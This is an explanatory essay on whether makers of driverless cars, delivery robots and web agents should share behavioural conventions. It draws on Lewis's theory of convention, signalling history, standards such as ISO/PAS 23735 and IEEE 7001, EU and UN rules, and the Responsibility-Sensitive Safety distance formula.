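# Shared behavioural conventions for AI agents: driverless cars, robots and web agents

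## What a behavioural convention is and why strangers need one

A behavioural convention is a regular way of acting that people follow, and expect others to follow, because everyone gains from matching expectations. People already rely on conventions, mostly without noticing, when they drive on the same side of the road or shake hands with the right hand. Driverless cars, robots and software agents now share streets, pavements and websites with people who have never dealt with them before. If these machines had conventions in common, whichever company made them, people meeting one for the first time would know roughly what it would do. It is an open question how much the companies that build or operate them should agree on.

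A pedestrian is waiting at a crossing without lights when a car with nobody in the driver's seat slows down as it comes near. The pedestrian has to guess whether the car has detected them, and whether it is slowing to let them cross or to let a passenger out. A human driver might answer both questions with a nod.

A wheelchair user faces a similar problem on the pavement. According to the Canadian magazine Policy Options, a delivery robot in Pittsburgh blocked a woman's way onto the pavement in 2019 after she had crossed a busy junction, leaving her in the road. Someone in that position must guess whether the robot has stopped for them, has broken down or is about to set off, and whether moving aside would help.

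The third case involves no physical danger. The owner of a small booking site notices a visitor filling in forms faster than anyone can type. The visitor may be a web agent, which is software that uses websites to carry out a task for a person, or a script hoarding tickets. The owner has to guess which it is and who will be responsible if the booking goes wrong.

### Bystanders and users

Each of these people is a bystander, someone who must deal with a machine they don't own, didn't choose and weren't trained to use. A passenger in a driverless car is a user, who has an app and a help line and after ten rides will know the quirks of that company's cars. A pedestrian has no manual and perhaps two seconds to decide what to do, and the next car may come from a different maker. Site owners can take longer to set a policy, but their servers still have to answer each request at once.

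Companies can explain odd behaviour afterwards, but that helps bystanders very little. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) reported that a woman running in Chicago had filmed a cluster of Coco delivery robots on the pavement. Coco blamed an error that made several robots reroute at once as they left their station. The runner still had to find a way past them. Girma (2020), who was walking with a guide dog, describes stopping to see how a pavement robot would react. It halted about a foot from the dog's nose and stayed there while Girma waited for it to identify a pedestrian and roll away.

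It is hard to say how often such meetings go badly. Policy Options cites a five-day study on the Northern Arizona University campus in 2021, in which observers logged 40 dangerous near-misses between pedestrians and delivery robots and another 60 moderate-risk interactions, with the robots mostly to blame. The magazine cautions that small field observations cannot capture the full range of conflicts.

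### What Lewis and Schelling meant by a convention

Most later writers on conventions start from the account the philosopher David Lewis gave in *Convention* (1969). Lewis builds his account on the coordination problem, in which two or more people must each choose what to do, their interests largely coincide, and more than one combination of choices would suit them all. For example, drivers on a two-lane road care little whether they drive on the left or the right, as long as the others do the same.

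Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out Lewis's full definition. A regularity in how a population behaves in some recurring situation is a convention when:

- everyone conforms to it;
- everyone expects everyone else to conform;
- everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions;
- everyone prefers universal conformity, so long as at least all but one conform;
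- everyone would likewise prefer universal conformity to some other, incompatible regularity, if at least all but one conformed to that.

All of this must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Lewis later relaxed the definition to allow occasional exceptions.

The last item on the list captures the arbitrariness of conventions, since a different convention would also have worked. Arbitrariness probably comes in degrees, as the philosopher Cailin O'Connor and others have argued against Lewis. The colour of a lamp is about as arbitrary as a signal can be, while slowing down to let someone cross is much less arbitrary because a slower car is less dangerous.

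Lewis's account also explains how strangers can coordinate. He points out that a driver who has been all over the United States and seen nearly everyone keep right can infer that an approaching stranger has mostly seen the same thing. The two can coordinate even if they have never seen any of the same cars, because each has seen examples of the same regularity.

Where no such history exists, people look for an option that stands out. Lewis took this idea from the economist Thomas Schelling, who had asked people where in New York they would go to meet a stranger if the two could not communicate. In an interview, *Thomas Schelling* (Steelman, 2005), Schelling said that a large share of the students he asked in the 1950s chose the information desk at Grand Central Station. Students at New England's single-sex colleges met their dates in New York, and their trains all went to that station. Students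 he asked in later decades almost never gave that answer. What stands out depends on a shared background, and an engineer who has spent years working on a robot has a rather different background from a passer-by.

Precedent can fail too. In Lewis's example, I rang you yesterday, the line went dead, and I rang back. Today you rang me, and the line has gone dead again. Yesterday's call supports "the same person calls back" just as well as "whoever placed the call calls back", so it does not settle who should ring back now. A pedestrian who has watched thousands of human drivers slow down has much the same problem when a driverless car slows down, because it is unclear which parts of that experience carry over.

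The theory needs two adjustments before it fits machines. First, the economist Ken Binmore argued in *Conventions* (2008) for a looser notion of convention, because new conventions could hardly ever take hold in a large society if they required common knowledge. That seems right for pavements and websites, where nobody could check what everyone knows about what everyone else knows. Second, Lewis's conditions concern preferences, and a delivery robot need not have any. Its maker is the one who gains or loses by whether the robot behaves as others expect.

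### One lamp with two meanings

Suppose a carmaker fits its cars with a blue-green lamp on the front. It can use the lamp to mean either that the car is giving way or that software is driving it. A pedestrian who sees the lamp has to choose between the same two meanings. Both gain if they choose the same meaning, and neither gains otherwise. In the table, the maker's payoff comes first and the pedestrian's second.

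| | Pedestrian reads "giving way" | Pedestrian reads "driving itself" |
|---|---|---|
| **Maker uses "giving way"** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Maker uses "driving itself"** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The game has two equilibria, which are combinations of choices where neither side could do better by changing only its own. Everybody takes the lamp to mean "giving way" in one and "driving itself" in the other. Each side scores 1 in both, so nothing in the game favours one over the other.

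Suppose two makers settle on different equilibria. Of every hundred cars that approach with the lamp lit, seventy use it to mean "giving way" and thirty to mean "driving itself", and the pedestrian cannot tell the makes apart. The pedestrian's best guess from the lamp alone is always the majority meaning, which is wrong in 30% of encounters. Switching between the two readings in proportion to the cars would be wrong in 42%. If the 70/30 split instead describes all cars on the road, the error rate among lit lamps is higher than 30%, because a "driving itself" lamp stays on for the whole trip while a "giving way" lamp comes on only occasionally. For example, if the majority's cars give way in half their encounters, a pedestrian who assumes the majority meaning is wrong about 46% of the time when the lamp is lit.

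For a pedestrian, some mistakes are worse than others, and a simple count of errors doesn't reflect this. Lewis works through a case where a risky option scores 3 if the guess behind it is right and −26 if it is wrong, while the cautious option scores 0 if the guess is right and 1 if it is wrong. The risky option is better only for someone more than 90% sure. Suppose the risky option is stepping into the road, and the cars in the minority are not stopping. At 70% confidence, stepping out scores 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 26 = −5.7 on average, and waiting scores 0.3. A sensible pedestrian therefore waits at every lamp, including those on the seventy cars that were giving way, so the minority's usage has made the signal useless for the majority as well. Lewis's figures are only illustrative, and if they reflected the real harm of being run over, the pedestrian would need to be far surer than 90%.

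Deciding who goes first usually involves a conflict of interest, unlike choosing what a lamp means in this example. Each party would rather go than wait, but both prefer either order to a collision or a standoff. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this an impure coordination problem, and it too has two equilibria, one for each order. Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025) describes what can happen when the parties reach neither. In West Hollywood in September 2025, a delivery robot kept swerving into the path of Mark Chaney's mobility scooter, then braked suddenly, and the two collided. Chaney said the robot had cut him off. The company, Serve Robotics, said the robot had been trying to give way before it stopped, according to Inside Edition's *Disabled Man In Mobility Scooter Upset After Serve Robotics Cart Clash* (2025). Both accounts could be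 true, because a manoeuvre designed to give way may look like cutting in to someone on a scooter.

### Conventions, norms, protocols and standards

People mostly keep to a convention without being made to, because breaking it hurts whoever breaks it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) notes that following a social norm, by contrast, is almost never in a person's immediate interest. It describes the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's view that people comply with a norm when they believe that enough others comply and that enough others expect them to, perhaps with a penalty if they don't. Take, for example, the norm of leaving kerb ramps clear. A robot parked on a ramp harms the wheelchair user and not the robot's maker, so the maker's self-interest will not keep the ramp clear.

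Moral norms, by contrast, do not depend on what others do. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Bicchieri's *Norms in the Wild* describes people who have an unconditional preference for behaving in a certain way. The state backs legal norms, which can cover the same behaviour as a convention without replacing it. Lewis says that if he expected everyone else to drive on the left, he would too, whatever the highway patrol thought. He also argues that conventions tend to become norms, because people who see someone break a convention will reproach or distrust them.

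*From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) defines a protocol as a set of rules for the format and exchange of data between systems. A protocol can specify how a web agent should phrase a request without specifying whether it should make one.

Standards can be formal or de facto. A formal standard is a written specification adopted by a recognised body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the vehicle engineers' association SAE or the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). Electropedia's *standard* (2013), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, adds that the document should rest on consensus and serve "common and repeated use". A de facto standard is a practice that has become widely adopted without a formal decision. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of the Model Context Protocol, a format for connecting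 AI agents to outside tools. Anthropic released it in November 2024, and it grew to support more than 170,000 tools without any standards body requiring it.

Official backing does not guarantee that a standard will be used. In the 1980s, European governments and IBM backed ISO's family of network protocols, but it lost to TCP/IP, which researchers and universities were already using. A formal standard for robot behaviour could also go unused, and it is not a convention until bystanders have learned to expect the behaviour it prescribes.

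### What makers could share

Machines give people information through explicit signals and implicit cues. An explicit signal is a light, sound, text or message whose purpose is to communicate, like the blue-green lamp. An implicit cue is information that people read from movement, such as a car slowing early or a robot edging forward. Roboticists call motion legible when an observer can quickly infer the robot's goal from it. Web agents have rough equivalents. The name an agent sends with its request is an explicit signal, and the speed and order of its clicks are implicit cues. Only implicit cues mattered in the West Hollywood collision, which suggests that agreement about lamps would not have prevented it.

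Makers could agree on what a signal means, so that a given lamp or tone always stands for the same thing. They could agree on a rule of conduct, for instance that robots never stop on a kerb ramp, or that web agents follow robots.txt, the file in which a website states which automated visitors may fetch which pages. Or they could agree on a form of identification, such as a number plate on a robot, or the signed requests of Web Bot Auth, a set of draft internet standards that let a site verify who operates an automated client. Agreeing on one of these does not settle the others, so a robot with a readable number plate can still block a kerb ramp.

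People who have thought about the problem hold roughly four views. Some think makers should agree on common signals and rules, so that a lamp or a manoeuvre means the same thing on every machine. Others think machines should follow the conventions people already have, because bystanders have spent their lives learning them. A third group cares less about uniform behaviour than about whether people can find out who operates a machine and hold that operator responsible. A fourth group would wait before setting conventions because they fear lock-in, where a convention persists because switching is too difficult, even though people know of a better one.

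## The view that makers should agree on common signals and rules

A bystander who has learned what a pulsing light means on one driverless car can apply that knowledge to the next only if its maker uses the light in the same way. *Principles for External Human–Machine Interfaces* (2023), a paper from the German Aerospace Center, the car-parts supplier Continental and three German universities, argues that other road users can form an accurate picture of what automated vehicles will do only if signals are consistent across manufacturers and situations.

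Suppose a person meets one driverless vehicle a week and needs five meetings to learn a signal. If all makers share the signal, that takes five weeks. If six makers each have their own, learning them all takes at least thirty weeks, and the person may mix them up. A weekend visitor has no time to learn a new signal, but might already know a shared one from home. Pedestrians also can't safely learn what a light means by trial and error, since they would have to step into the road to test it.

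Children and disabled people probably lose most when makers use different signals. Children have had fewer encounters to learn from, and they see a car from a lower angle than adults do. A blind pedestrian can't watch the car slow down, and would have very little to rely on if six makers used six different tones. But a common signal only helps people who can perceive it. The 2023 paper gives the example of a visually impaired person with a guide dog at a crossing, facing a vehicle that communicates only by light. If every maker adopted only that light, no vehicle's signal would reach this pedestrian.

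### Ships, brake lights and emergency stops

Ships have had common signals since the nineteenth century. A ship under way at night shows a red light on its left (port) side, a green light on its right (starboard) side and a white light at the stern. When two power-driven ships are on crossing courses, the one that has the other on its starboard side must give way, and the other holds its course and speed. The lights match this rule, because the ship that must give way sees the other's red light and the other ship sees a green one. When two power-driven ships meet head-on, both turn to starboard. Turning to port would work just as well if everyone did it, so the rule is a convention in Lewis's sense.

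Britain required lights on steamships in 1848. It agreed a set of rules with France in 1863, and more than thirty seafaring countries had adopted them by the end of 1864. Today's version is the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, which governments agreed in 1972. This precedent shows that strangers can coordinate through shared signals, but ships' officers study the rules and sit examinations on them, so it doesn't show that untrained people can do the same.

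Brake lights are a closer match. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2025), a guidance document on how automated vehicles should communicate, includes a short history of them. In the 1910s some cars had a single lamp on the left rear with the word STOP on the lens. Others showed SLOW when the driver pressed either the clutch or the brake, and STOP when the driver pressed both. On some cars the lamp was green while the driver pressed the accelerator and red otherwise. People worried that drivers would confuse red lamps with railway signals. American rules still allowed yellow brake lights in the 1960s, but by then no manufacturer used them, so makers had settled on red before the law required it.

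A brake light is easy to trust because it almost always comes on when the driver brakes, and only then. However, makers don't always settle on the best design. Almost all European cars had switched from swinging indicator arms to flashing lamps by 1965, although a 1952 study that ISO cites had found that people reacted faster to the arms at night.

The third precedent is the emergency stop on machinery, a red button on a yellow background. Under the standard ISO 13850, pressing it must override the machine's other functions. The button stays engaged until someone resets it by hand, and resetting it must not restart the machine. ISO first published the standard in 1996, after a similar European standard of 1992. Because the design is shared, a worker can stop a lathe they have never seen before. The button lets people control a machine, while a lamp only informs them. Makers of pavement robots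 might reasonably object to one, since any passer-by could strand a robot for fun.

### What silly rules can reveal

Common rules might also help people judge whether others follow rules in general. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) distinguishes important rules from what it calls silly rules. Following an important rule, such as a speed limit, directly benefits someone else, while following a silly rule directly benefits nobody. The paper's example of a silly rule comes from the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil, whose men put dark feathers on their arrows and mock the one man who uses bright ones.

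To see what such rules are good for, they simulated groups of 100 members under these assumptions:

- Each member either always punishes rule-breaking or never does.
- In each interaction, two members meet. One is the potential victim and the other an onlooker. An outsider obeys the rule if the onlooker is a punisher and breaks it otherwise.
- Under an important rule, the victim gains 1 if the outsider obeys and loses 1 if not. Under a silly rule, the victim gets 0 either way.
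- Punishers pay a small cost in every interaction to show that they are punishers.
- Members know the rules and the payoffs, but not what share of the group are punishers. They update their estimate as they go, and can leave for good with a payoff of 0.
- Silly interactions come on top of important ones and do not replace them.

Costs aside, membership is worthwhile if more than half the group are punishers. In the first simulation, 60% were punishers, and members were already confident of this, as if they had observed 30 punishers and 20 non-punishers, so silly rules only added costs. As the cost of signalling rose, groups with many silly rules shrank and collapsed more often than groups with few.

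The result changed when members were less sure of their estimates. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues kept the true share and the average estimate at 60%, but gave members only as much confidence as two observations would. One meeting with a non-punisher then cuts the estimate from 60% to 40%, below the break-even point. In the confident group, the same meeting would cut it only to about 59%. After one observation, an unsure member who relied only on the estimate would have a 40% chance of wrongly concluding that the group wasn't worth staying in. After ten observations, the chance would be about 17%.

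Silly rules supply those extra observations with little burden on members. When they governed nine in ten interactions and the burden of signalling was low, about 75% of groups still existed after 250 rounds, and the average group had 50 members left. Each round was long enough for one important interaction per member on average. Groups that survived with fewer silly rules still lost most of their members before they stabilised. In another simulation, the true share of punishers fell to 40%, which made members better off leaving, and groups with many silly rules broke up faster.

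Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove a limiting result for the case where signalling is free. Let *d* be the proportion of interactions that involve silly rules. A member can watch 1/√(1 − *d*) interactions before deciding whether to stay, and on average only √(1 − *d*) of them are important. If *d* is 0.9999, the member can watch 100 interactions with about a 1% chance that any of them is important. As *d* approaches 1, the member learns the true share of punishers at almost no risk. A later paper, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), extended the idea to agents that learn by trial and error.

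Applied to machines, the argument would go roughly like this. Suppose all delivery robots had to keep to the right of the pavement. Someone who had seen a new company's robots do this twenty times would have some evidence about the company before meeting one of its robots at a kerb ramp.

The analogy is loose, however. The simulated members already know all the rules and are unsure only about enforcement, whereas a person meeting a new robot may not know the rules. The model also assumes that anyone who punishes silly violations punishes important ones too. A robot company could easily make its robots keep right but neglect giving way, because keeping right costs it almost nothing and giving way slows deliveries. Keeping right would be better evidence that a robot will also give way if one regulator enforced both rules. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave open whether large numbers of self-driving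 cars that ignored silly rules would make human groups less stable.

### Proposals for vehicles and robots

ISO's 2025 guidance, ISO/PAS 23735, covers vehicles that always drive themselves, from cars to heavy lorries and buses. It recommends that makers coordinate a vehicle's lights with its movement and choose their colour, brightness and position with other road users in mind. One reason is that people lose signals they rely on when a car has no driver. In one study that ISO cites, 84% of pedestrians sought eye contact with drivers. Toyota, whose safety research centre contributed to the document, stresses that a vehicle's movement can also communicate and may make some hardware unnecessary.

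The document is voluntary, and ISO intends it as groundwork for later standards. It covers only visual communication, so it does little to help the guide-dog user at the crossing.

The 2023 paper proposes 17 principles, ten on how an automated vehicle should communicate and seven on when. They came out of a German research project that included more than 40 user studies and expert workshops. Makers who adopted them would, among other things:

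- use the same basic signals on cars, buses and shuttles, and ideally the same ones worldwide;
- never let a light contradict the vehicle's movement;
- announce what the vehicle will do, without telling pedestrians what *they* should do;
- stick to an offer to give way until the other person has left the area;
- show permanently that the vehicle is driving itself, whenever the person at the wheel is not responsible for driving.

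The principles specify no colours or light patterns, so two makers could follow all of them and still confuse people. The paper acknowledges that they may not fully cover the needs of disabled people. Regulation was another obstacle when the paper appeared, because the United Nations lighting rules that many countries follow did not permit additional visual signals. Connected Automated Driving's *2025 Gaps and Recommendations* (2025) counted 341 published standards on connected and automated driving, but still listed standard messages about a vehicle's intentions as a gap.

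The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE, 2022) published a broader standard on transparency, IEEE 7001, which applies to both robots and software. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe the draft they helped to write. The draft grades a system from 0 to 5 separately for users, the public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. To reach level 1 for bystanders, a system must be clearly recognisable as an autonomous system and must identify itself at the start of any interaction. Higher levels also require warnings and information about the data the system collects.

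A maker can comply with the draft without doing any of this, because it only has to reach level 1 for one group. A delivery robot could comply because its owner gets a manual explaining how it behaves, even if people on the pavement are told nothing. Winfield and colleagues accept that simply claiming compliance would mislead, and want makers to report the level for each group. Bystanders would benefit more if a city or regulator required makers to meet the bystander level before their machines could operate.

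### Four rules for software agents

Linear, which makes project-planning software, has published *Agent Interaction Guidelines (AIG)* for agents that work alongside people. Under these guidelines, an agent should disclose what it is, use the platform's normal controls, acknowledge requests at once, show what it is doing, and withdraw when asked, and a human must always remain responsible for its work. The guidelines are written for colleagues in a shared workspace, who can look up what an agent has done, whereas the owner of a website that an agent visits usually can't.

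Together with IEEE 7001 and the rules that developers already write for their own agents, they suggest four candidates for a common set. Each still leaves something for makers to settle:

- **Disclose being an agent.** The agent tells people that it is software. Makers would have to decide whether a label in the request it sends to a website is enough, or whether a person must be able to see it.
- **Ask before irreversible acts.** The agent gets its user's approval before it pays, deletes or sends something. Makers would need a shared view of what counts as irreversible, since some bookings come with a refund and others don't.
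- **Stop when told.** Linear wants an agent to step back immediately and return only after a clear signal. On the open web, it is unclear whether a site owner should be able to give that order, or only the agent's user.
- **Leave a record.** For accident investigators, the draft of IEEE 7001 goes from a simple recording device at level 1 to a log of the reasons for a robot's decisions at level 4. A web agent would need some equivalent, and makers would have to agree on who may read it.

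The best evidence on what people want from such agents comes from programmers. In *Towards AI as a Collaborative Partner*, Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied 91 files in which Google developers had written rules for their coding agents. They sorted the rules from 15 files by hand into 15 kinds of behaviour, then had a language model sort the rest. In a check on five files, 94% of the labels the model assigned were correct, and it assigned 91% of the labels it should have.

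About 92% of the files had rules about a project's own procedures and conventions, and 90% had instructions to understand the project before acting. Only 25% covered when the agent should ask for help, for example before high-stakes actions. Another 20% had instructions to work out what the developer meant, in some cases without stopping to ask. A rule that agents must always ask first would therefore annoy some of the people it was meant to protect, unless it applied only to acts that are hard to undo.

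These percentages are a rough guide to what matters to developers, because the researchers collected the files in July 2025, about a month after Google introduced them, and developers don't need to write a rule for something the agent already does. The developers were also users, all at one company, so the files are weak evidence of what a stranger would want.

Dong and colleagues also interviewed 15 experienced engineers at Google. The engineers expected junior colleagues to pick up a team's unwritten norms over time, but expected agents to improve only if someone guided them. This supports the case for common defaults, since an agent that can't pick up local rules on its own needs something to fall back on.

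### Disclosure laws already in force

Of the four rules, disclosure has gone furthest in law. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, and as the law firm Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) confirms, the changes that postponed other parts of the Act left it in place. Companies that provide AI systems must design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* names AI agents explicitly and gives four conditions for the duty to apply:

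- the system counts as an AI system under the Act;
- its maker designed it for a genuine two-way exchange;
- the AI itself communicates with the person, without a human intermediary;
- the other party is a human being.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The only grace period, for machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, ended on 2 December 2026.

How these conditions apply to agents depends largely on how regulators read them. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text*, the draft guidelines require an agent to disclose that it is an AI to third parties it deals with as well as to its own user. If the provider can't reliably rule out contact with people, the agent must be ready to disclose this. The final guidelines also have specific wording on agents, according to Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines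 mean for providers and deployers* (2026). They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

Article 50 would probably do little for the bystanders in the earlier examples. A robot that halts on the pavement is not having a two-way exchange with anyone and is obviously a machine. A web agent that fills in a booking form may deal only with the site's software, and the Commission excludes communication between machines from the duty. The duty would probably apply if the agent emailed the owner to ask about a room.

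American state laws are narrower, and neither California's nor Utah's creates a general duty for agents to announce themselves. California's bot law, in force since July 2019, bans using a bot to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. Since 2024, Utah has required businesses to tell consumers they are dealing with generative AI if they ask, with stricter duties for some licensed professions.

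### Can one signal suit every setting?

The main objection to common signals is that they may not suit any particular setting well. A tone loud enough for a busy junction would wake patients on a hospital ward. ISO itself warns that having all automated vehicles slow down and stop in the same way may work in some regions but confuse people in others. The 17 principles are based on German practice, and *Principles for External Human–Machine Interfaces* acknowledges that other countries may need to adapt them. The Google files also support this objection, since almost all contained local conventions and some included instructions for the agent to put local style ahead of general guides.

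Supporters can reply that makers need to agree on only a few signals and rules. Ships share lights and steering rules but differ in almost everything else, and ISO 13850 covers only a small part of a machine's design. IEEE 7001 was similarly intended to provide general definitions, with more detailed standards for fields such as vehicles or healthcare beneath it.

This reply seems right for signals whose form is nearly arbitrary and that strangers need to understand immediately, such as the colour of a lamp or a sound that means "this robot has broken down". It works less well for rules about how large a gap a car should leave when turning, or how close a robot may pass to someone, because the best answer depends on the place.

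But a small core solves less of the problem. A pedestrian who sees a lamp showing that software is driving still doesn't know whether the car has detected them. If supporters add rules about movement to fill that gap, the objection about local differences applies again.

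## The view that machines should follow the conventions people already have

Local people mostly know the best way to behave already when it depends on the place. The second view is that makers should build machines that learn these habits, so that people have nothing new to learn about machines.

Part of the argument is that machines can adapt more easily than people. A maker can change a whole fleet's behaviour with one software update, whereas every resident of a city would have to learn separately what a new lamp means. Young children and people with dementia might never learn this, but many of them know what it means when a car slows down well before a crossing.

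Makers would not have to negotiate with each other either. Two companies that have never spoken will build cars that behave roughly alike if both copy the same careful drivers, for the same reason that Lewis's two American drivers both keep right. The first company to copy them benefits at once, whereas the first to fit a new lamp gains little until others fit it too. Robots on pavements can copy pedestrians' habits, such as stepping aside for a pram and trying not to stop dead in a doorway.

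A person who visits a booking site reads a page or two, fills in a form and leaves, so a web agent that did the same would put little strain on the site. But the more closely the agent imitates a person, the harder it is for the site's owner to tell that it is software. Copying people on the web therefore conflicts with the rule that agents should disclose what they are, a problem that hardly arises for a robot on a pavement.

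### The careful and competent driver

Britain has written a version of this view into law. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles designed to make authorised self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make roads safer overall. According to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*, British law already holds human drivers to the "careful and competent" standard.

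The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation paper from June, proposes ten principles. The consultation closed on 9 September, as the law firm CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* notes. Four of the ten draft principles bear directly on conventions:

- Vehicles should follow traffic law and the Highway Code, Britain's official guide for road users.
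- They should behave predictably, which includes acting in ways other road users understand and signalling clearly what they are about to do.
- They should interact safely with all road users, and show consideration for those most at risk, such as children and disabled people.
- Their designers should take account of the territory where they will operate.

The last of these also covers the data a maker uses to train its vehicle on human driving or compare it with human drivers. The data should come from comparable places and represent British drivers who are sober, attentive and obey the rules. The department says that a careful and competent driver is better than the average one, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or careless.

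That choice is sensible for safety but can make cars less predictable. If most drivers on a certain road go slightly over the limit, a car that keeps to the limit is driving carefully and competently, but not quite as the driver behind expects. The department accepts that automated driving may sometimes "look and feel different to a human" and that this could bring new risks in mixed traffic. For example, a car might brake for a child whom no human driver could have seen yet, which would make it safer than a careful driver but would surprise whoever was following.

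The standard has also been hard to define. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it, and many wanted to know what it meant. In six workshops that the department commissioned, people often found the phrase ambiguous, though they could easily describe careful driving as a set of behaviours, such as anticipating hazards and choosing a suitable speed.

The department has therefore based its principles on behaviours that examiners can test. It decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, because Britain has no large self-driving fleet to supply the data. Britain's driving-test agency has helped adapt the framework that examiners use for learner drivers. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a stricter standard for automated lane-keeping systems, which would compare them with a driver good enough to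 start training as a driving examiner.

### What the UN rules require

On 24 June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted a similar benchmark when it approved the first global rules for automated driving systems. According to Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, the central requirement is that a system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver and must not create unreasonable risk for its occupants or other road users.

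The rules come in two versions because countries belong to different vehicle agreements. UN Regulation 185, for countries that approve vehicles before sale, including those of the EU, is not yet in force. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), UN News expected the new rules to take effect within about a month, but on 30 July the United Nations (2026) formally notified member countries that they have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth object, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027.

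The other version, Global Technical Regulation 26, also covers countries such as the United States, where makers certify their own vehicles. It has no direct legal force. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, each country is expected to start its own process for adopting the rules and can decline if it gives written reasons. In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley predicts that the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its own regulations.

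Both versions contain fairly little about how vehicles should behave towards other people on the road. Sidley quotes a draft under which "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision" and the system must detect and respond to whatever is relevant to driving. The draft sets no numerical requirements, but a maker must submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. The maker must then monitor its vehicles in use and report safety problems.

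The regulation also restricts vehicles from disrupting traffic unreasonably. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), an entry on a site that tracks vehicle rules, describes British proposals for guidance on what ordinary traffic involves. A driverless car that joins a motorway or waits to turn across oncoming traffic may make others adjust their speed, and the proposed guidance treats this as normal interaction. Without this allowance, the safest way to comply would be to wait until the road was empty, which drivers do not expect of each other.

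At a meeting in May 2026, Sentient Futures, a group concerned with the welfare of animals and other non-humans, proposed adding animals to the definition of other road users, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced*. Some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects. Participants put off a decision, though the draft already described animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists.

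Makers have wide freedom to decide what a competent and careful driver would do. Under the proposed wording in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, they must explain how they chose their benchmark and allow for national differences. They may use a reference-driver model, a list of behaviours or both, and no method is presumed to be better than the others. Two makers could therefore satisfy the same authority with different ideas of a good driver.

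### Turning driving norms into formulas

In 2017, three researchers at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems, tried to state such norms precisely. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical reading of the legal duty to take reasonable care. It starts from five rules that most drivers would recognise:

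- Do not hit someone from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Right of way is given, not taken.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- If you can avoid an accident without causing another, you must.

Part of the motivation was that counting accident-free miles would take too long. At an average of 30 miles per hour, a maker would have to drive about 30 billion miles to show statistically that a car causes one fatality per billion hours, and in principle would have to start again after each software change. A proof that the car follows certain rules would avoid this.

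For the first rule, RSS calculates the smallest safe gap between two cars travelling in the same direction:

*d* = *v*ᵣ·*ρ* + ½·*a*·*ρ*² + (*v*ᵣ + *ρ*·*a*)² / (2·*b*ₘᵢₙ) − *v*_f² / (2·*b*ₘₐₓ)

The symbols have these meanings:

- *d* is the gap, from the front of the rear car to the back of the car ahead (if the result is negative, the required gap is zero);
- *v*ᵣ and *v*_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars;
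- *ρ* is the rear car's response time;
- *a* is the hardest the rear car might accelerate during that time;
- *b*ₘᵢₙ is the least braking the rear car commits to once it has responded;
- *b*ₘₐₓ is the hardest braking it assumes the front car will do.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it responds, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the braking distance of the car ahead. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, *a* is 2 m/s², *b*ₘᵢₙ is 4 m/s² and *b*ₘₐₓ is 8 m/s². The gap is then 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres. If the rear car commits to braking at 6 m/s² instead of 4, its braking distance falls to 36.75 metres and the gap falls to 22 metres.

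| Rear car brakes at least | Front car brakes at most | Minimum gap | Gap in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 40.4 m | 2.0 |
| 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 22.0 m | 1.1 |
| 4 m/s² | no limit | 65.4 m | 3.3 |

The last row is based on the assumption that the car ahead could stop instantly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that this much caution would prevent traffic from flowing normally.

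The proof that a car following the rule never hits the one in front works by induction. The car sets off only when the gap is safe. If the gap later becomes too small, the car responds within *ρ* seconds and then brakes at *b*ₘᵢₙ or harder, and the formula guarantees enough room for that. The car either regains a safe gap or stops in time, after which the same reasoning applies. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) built formal models of these distance rules and proved theorems about them, for cars travelling in the same direction and for those driving towards each other.

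The guarantee depends on the assumptions. If the car in front brakes at 10 m/s² when the formula assumed at most 8, a gap of 40.4 metres could be five metres too short. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore argue that regulators should set the assumed values, since setting them means deciding what drivers may reasonably expect of one another.

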